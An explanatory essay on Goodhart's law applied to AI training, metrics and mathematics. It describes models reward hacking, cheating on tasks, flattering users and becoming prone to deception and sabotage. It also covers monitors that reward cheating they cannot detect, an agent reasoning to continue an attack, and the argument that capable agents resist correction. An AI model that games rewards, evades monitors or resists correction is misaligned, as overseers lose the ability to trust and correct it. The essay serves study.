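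The model had mostly stopped answering. The share of responses with a proper "yes" or "no" fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. Of the 35 or so that still had one, 65.7% were correct, but that is too few responses to show whether the model's legal reasoning had changed. The missing answers may have been cut off. The prompt asked for the answer at the end, and responses were limited to 256 tokens (roughly, word fragments), but the reward kept rising with length beyond that limit. By the end of training, responses were reaching the limit. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge this possibility and say that a test with a higher limit would settle it.

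They compare their result to the curves of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, but it lacks the initial rise seen in those curves. At three early checkpoints, accuracy on the smaller set was 50%, 44% and 33%. The experiment used one model and one random seed. It shows clear reward hacking, but this is Goodharting only in the loose sense, because the reward did not include correctness and there was little reason for accuracy to improve at any stage.

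### Remedies in training

Developers can have a second model watch for cheating and penalise it in training, but METR warns that this also rewards cheating that the monitor cannot detect. METR would rather use the monitor to find loopholes in the scoring and close them. Another approach is to tell the model during training that reward hacking is allowed. Rogero reports that Anthropic had some success with this. Models that learned to reward hack had also become more prone to deception and sabotage, and the permission made that less likely. Nobody fully understands why this works, and the method has known gaps.

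Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, change what the training maximizes. They start from a reference policy that the developer already trusts, and assume that proxy and true reward have a correlation of r when the agent follows it. Many possible true rewards fit that description. Liu and colleagues train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of them. They show that a new policy improves on the reference policy by at least

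r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

where P is the gain in average proxy reward and χ² measures how far the new behaviour has moved from the old. (The formula counts gains in standard deviations under the reference policy.) The first term gives credit for a higher proxy score, and the second takes it away for behaviour that the reference policy rarely shows.

In Gans's example, r is 0.88. For a model that always gives answer C, the formula allows a loss of up to 2.2 standard deviations, which equals the actual loss. The policy with the best guarantee gives A about 96% of the time and C about 4%, for an average quality of 0.88, slightly better than the peak of ordinary training. The example makes the method look better than it is, because with only three answers very few true rewards are possible.

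Liu and colleagues tested the method in five settings, including simulated traffic control, pandemic policy and the training of a language model on ratings. It had better worst-case results than ORPO, an earlier method that also penalises departures from a reference policy, and was competitive with it on the true reward. The worst-case gain is partly expected, because the method trains for it. Part of the gain came from estimating more carefully how far behaviour had moved, which improved ORPO's worst case too. The developer still has to guess r, because no principled way of choosing it exists. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result.

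The economist Daron Acemoglu argues in *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (2026) that AI companies train models relentlessly on user approval, engagement, task completion and benchmark scores. In his view, a model that maximizes task completion learns to cheat, and one that maximizes approval learns to flatter and to sound confident when it is wrong. His main evidence is the Hugging Face attack, in which one agent's reasoning included the words "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

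Acemoglu also suspects that the damage spreads because companies retrain an entire general model for each new task, though he accepts that nobody can be sure. He proposes using simpler metrics that are harder to game and confining models to well-defined fields such as legal work. The first part of his argument fits METR's findings well. His remedy fits less well with Sahoo and Shenk's experiment, in which a model confined to legal questions and given three very simple metrics stopped answering the questions. Simple metrics are often the easiest to game, so a developer may have to choose between simplicity and resistance to gaming.

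## How far the law applies

If simple metrics are easy to game and nobody can write down a complete one, it may seem that optimizing a proxy must always go wrong. The argument runs:

1. Every proxy leaves out something that matters.
2. Optimization sacrifices whatever the proxy leaves out.
3. Therefore, optimizing any proxy hard enough does harm.

This claim is much stronger than Goodhart's remark that regularities "tend to" collapse under pressure. It is also false as stated, although a narrower version is defensible.

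### Hand-washing, thermostats and smallpox

The economist Noah Smith gives a counterexample in *Two versions of Goodhart's Law* (2013), a post on the blog Noahpinion. Populations that washed their hands more had less communicable disease. Governments then made laws to encourage food workers to wash their hands, and schools taught children to do it, yet the correlation held. Similarly, people drive less when petrol becomes more expensive, even when a tax causes the increase.

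One commenter pointed out that hand-washing prevents disease, so causal Goodhart is no threat here. Another objected that people would lie about washing their hands if the rewards were large enough. Someone answered that some people already lie, but far more comply. The objector replied that this depends on how much money is at stake and how easy the number is to fudge.

Both sides have a point, because governments have put only mild pressure on hand-washing. A restaurant that maximized hand-washing would have no time to serve meals. The example refutes the claim that any pressure breaks a regularity, but it doesn't show what happens under extreme pressure.

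Smith does accept a narrower law, that financial assets become unreliable economic indicators once a government tries to regulate them. For this to happen, the policy only has to work. The economist Milton Friedman's thermostat analogy shows why. A good thermostat makes the furnace burn more fuel on cold days and so keeps the room at 20 degrees. An observer would find no correlation between fuel and room temperature, even though the fuel heats the room. The correlation is missing because the thermostat works, so a missing correlation is not in itself evidence of harm.

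In *goodhart as epistemologist*, a post on the newsletter Back of Mind, Dan Davies argues that the law is about proxies for things that policymakers cannot observe directly, rather than about all targets. A thermostat targets the temperature it measures, and temperature remains a good measure. The number of smallpox infections likewise remains a good measure for a campaign to eliminate smallpox. Davies notes in a follow-up, *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, that Goodhart advised on the 1989 New Zealand law that began modern inflation targeting, so he could hardly have opposed targets in general. Davies recommends targeting the thing one cares about, and thinks that "teaching to the test" is a failure to test the right things.

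A reader of the follow-up replied that nobody can count smallpox cases, only detected or reported ones. An official could reduce detected cases by testing less, and reported cases by threatening the people who report them. Davies had already conceded that gaming is a wider problem than Goodhart's law, and the follow-up also treats inaccurate counts as a separate problem. But this separation is hard to maintain, because if officials are judged by the number of reported cases, that number is a proxy for actual cases and can stop tracking them for the reasons Campbell gave.

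Davies's advice still makes sense as a matter of degree, since a count of reported cases is much closer to the goal than M3 was to inflation. The reader's reply supports the premise that every proxy leaves something out, but it does not show that the omission must cause harm. Health officials relied on reported cases throughout the campaign that eradicated smallpox. It also helps if the people held accountable for a number do not produce it. One reader observed that nobody should want a central bank to compile the inflation statistics.

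### What happens to the things a proxy leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) formalized the general argument in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person wants more of each of several features of the world. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another. The person gives a robot a proxy that counts only some of the features, and the robot raises the proxy as far as resources allow.

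They prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every feature missing from the proxy will be at its lowest possible level. If one of these features were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a feature the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy further, so the state would not be final. This supports the premise that optimization sacrifices what the proxy leaves out, at least where everything competes for the same resources.

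Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of these four quantities, whose squares cannot add up to more than 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. In a made-up case, revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the robot shifts resources evenly from diversity and well-being to revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when all four are at 5. It then falls to about 14, when revenue and engagement reach 7.1 and the other two reach zero.

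A second theorem assumes that the possible states above any given level of value do not extend without limit in any direction (in mathematical terms, that they form a compact set). Under this assumption, if a proxy omits a feature that can fall far enough, the robot will eventually push total value below any given level, however low.

The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this proviso matters a great deal. Neth's example has two features, x and y, which could be happiness and beauty. Value is x + y, limited resources keep 2^x + 2^y at or below 20, and a robot maximizes x alone. Value is highest, at about 6.64, when x and y are both about 3.32. The table assumes the robot uses up any spare resources before it reduces y.

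| Starting point (x, y) | Value at the start | Value when spare resources run out | Final value if y cannot fall below 0 | Final value if y can fall to −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 6.58 | 4.25 | −0.68 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 6 | 4.25 | −0.68 |

When y cannot fall below zero, the robot always ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero. That is a clear loss for someone who started at (3, 3), but a small gain for someone who started at (2, 2). Both would have done better to stop the robot when the spare resources ran out. If y has no lower limit, the harm has no limit either, because x can never exceed about 4.32 however much the robot takes from y.

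Neth also finds the theorem's assumption too strong, because it excludes every case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get. The robot would make the same mistake even if there were such a limit.

Neth therefore proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if, in every state with the highest possible value, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. Maximizing the proxy will then miss the best outcome. Actual Balance holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today. Maximizing the proxy will then eventually be worse than doing nothing. Someone at (3, 3) meets both conditions, while someone at (2, 2) meets only Minimal Balance. Neth's example is a university department that counts publications. It might gain by publishing more papers of slightly less significance, but no number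 of worthless papers would make up for the lost significance.

The conditions can fail. In another of Neth's examples, value is x + 2y, x + y cannot exceed 5, and the robot maximizes y. It drives x to zero, and value reaches 10, the highest possible, even though the proxy left out x, which also mattered. The general argument therefore needs a further premise, that what the proxy leaves out is worth more than whatever the robot can gain by destroying it. Neth thinks this is often true, since people can rarely measure everything they value. But the results describe only where optimization ends up, and Neth acknowledges that they don't show how soon the harm begins.

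Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest changing the proxy as optimization proceeds, so that the robot always trades the least important feature for the most important one. Neth replies that anyone who could measure how much each feature matters would hardly need a proxy. A more modest approach is to stop when value starts to fall and build a better proxy. This only requires noticing the fall, but even that is difficult if the damage appears late or could have another cause.

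Besides leaving something out, a proxy can fail by rewarding a means to the goal as well as the goal itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that earns a large reward for reaching its goal and a twentieth as much for remaining at a useful stage on the way. After reaching the goal, the agent must spend a long time in an ordinary state, so on average it earns more by staying at the intermediate stage forever.

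### When the errors are larger than the achievements

Other researchers treat the gap between proxy and goal as a random error and ask what happens when someone selects for very high scores. In the regressional example, errors were normally distributed and the expected goal value was half the score, so more selection always helped. Suppose the goal is distributed as before, but the errors follow a standard Cauchy distribution, in which extreme values are far more common. The expected goal value is now about 0.72 for a score of 3, 0.20 for a score of 10, and 0.02 for a score of 100. A candidate who scores 100 is almost certainly an ordinary one with an enormous error, because errors that large are rare but goal values that large are practically impossible.

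Selection of this kind eventually becomes useless, but it is no worse than choosing at random. If the errors are independent of the goal, better candidates are at least as likely to clear any cut-off, so those who clear it are, on average, no worse than the whole pool. Selection can do worse than chance only if large errors tend to go with bad outcomes, as when a robot raises its score by depleting things its proxy leaves out.

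*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) summarises theorems by El-Mhamdi and Hoang and by Majka and El-Mhamdi on how far the law applies. Optimizing a proxy stays useful if extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors in the proxy. As extreme errors become relatively more common, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top scorers shrinks to zero or turns negative. In the worst cases, the expected value of the goal falls without limit. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs cover only particular families of distributions.

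Maier and colleagues use these results to argue for limiting the optimization of general-purpose AI. Training never produces a model that fully satisfies its objective, because models are finite, data are incomplete and the search for the best settings stops early. The objective also never fully captures what the developers want, so there is always a gap between the goal and what the model does. Since nobody can write the goal down, nobody can tell how common extreme errors are. The researchers consider the harmful case a plausible default because human preferences are complex and leave many things open. They also expect capable agents to resist correction, since staying in operation helps with almost any objective, and this could make the damage permanent. They propose stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restricting model capacity.

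The argument is weakest where it moves from errors of unknown size to harmful ones. A long list of things the objective leaves open shows that errors will occur, but not that the largest errors will outweigh the largest benefits. A developer who can't predict the breaking point may still notice it during training, unless the model hides the damage or the damage is immediate. The argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that AI systems will resist correction, which the theorems about errors do not address. The remedy is also hard to apply, because a developer who does not know where the breaking point is cannot know how large a margin to leave. Maier and colleagues give a good reason for caution where mistakes would be irreversible, but they do not show that a general limit is necessary or where it should be.

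### Correcting for known gaming

Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, show that a predictor can sometimes undo the effect completely. They consider a statistician who fits a formula to honest data and then publishes it. A lender, for example, might use such a formula to score loan applicants. Applicants who know the formula can then inflate the figures they report, at a cost.

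If the formula multiplies a figure by β, inflating that figure by an amount a raises the score by βa. Suppose doing so costs the applicant (c/2)a². The applicant does best by choosing a = β/c, which raises the score by β²/c. With β = 2 and c = 4, every applicant inflates the figure by 0.5 and gains 1 point. A lender who foresees this can subtract 1 from every score, and the predictions will be as accurate as they were with uninflated figures.

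Applicants keep gaming the figure because anyone who stopped would receive a score 1 point too low, even though each spends 0.5 on it and gains nothing over the others. The lender could discourage this by giving the figure less weight. Halving β to 1 would cut score inflation to a quarter of a point, but the formula would then fit honest data less well.

The correction works because the lender has honest data and knows the cost of gaming, which is the same for every applicant. If some applicants could game at half the cost (c = 2), they would gain 2 points instead of 1, and no single deduction would be right for both groups. If the cost depended on the percentage by which applicants inflate a figure, the lender would have to change β instead of subtracting a constant.

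AI developers may have something like honest data, such as people's ratings of answers that a model wrote before it was trained on those ratings. But they do not know how hard each loophole is for a model to find, and the difficulty changes as models become more capable. Some loopholes also raise the reward far more than others. Subtracting the same amount from every answer's reward would achieve nothing, because training depends on which answers score higher than others.

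### Famous problems as a proxy for understanding

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems (De Toffoli and Duede, *After Math*, 2026). Three days later, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, and that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. Their argument has the same form as Goodhart's law, although they never mention it.

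This is a hard case because the proofs are correct. An AI's proof establishes a theorem as firmly as a person's does, whereas a pupil can learn to pass a test without knowing the subject. The Riemann hypothesis was also solved in November. As djbinder (2026) notes in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a theorem stays proven once someone has proved it. The count of solved problems is still accurate.

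We can no longer infer understanding from solutions. Until recently, people could solve a famous problem only by finding new ideas, which other mathematicians could then study, so a solution was, in the medallists' words, "a certain sign of new insights". A machine can now produce the proof before any person has understood it. This is Goodhart's law in its original sense, as with M3. In Garrabrant's classification, the case is closest to the causal type, because human understanding used to produce the proofs and machines can now produce them too.

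The medallists also make a stronger claim, that the mass production of results could "destroy fertile ground". Companies rush to announce solutions without a proper write-up, and students lose problems that would have developed their skills. People can learn from problems they don't solve. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about 11. He failed, but he discovered something about sequences of differences that made later lessons on polynomials much easier to understand.

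The stronger claim holds only if solving problems by machine uses up something that human understanding needs. That could be mathematicians' time, if they have to check and understand a large number of proofs, or students' motivation to try. Both effects are plausible, but the statement gives no evidence of how large they are.

Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, agreed with much of the statement but did not sign it. While some mathematicians solve problems mainly in order to understand, he is among those who mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means, so for them solutions were never just a proxy. *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), on the site Proofs and Prompts, adds further objections. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that mathematicians have always relied on theorems they haven't fully digested, and that ideas of what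 counts as understanding change. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher, agrees that understanding is the point, but observes that universities were rewarding people for the number of papers they published long before AI could write any.

Sanderson (2026), who makes mathematics videos, proposes a different measure. Universities would give academic credit, as they have for proofs, for "motivated explanations", which show how someone could have thought of an idea. Sanderson accepts that judging these explanations is more subjective than judging proofs, and that no program will ever check them the way the proof checker Lean checks proofs. AI systems could write them too, so a good explanation would not prove that its author had understood anything. But it would still help readers understand, unlike a proof that nobody can follow.
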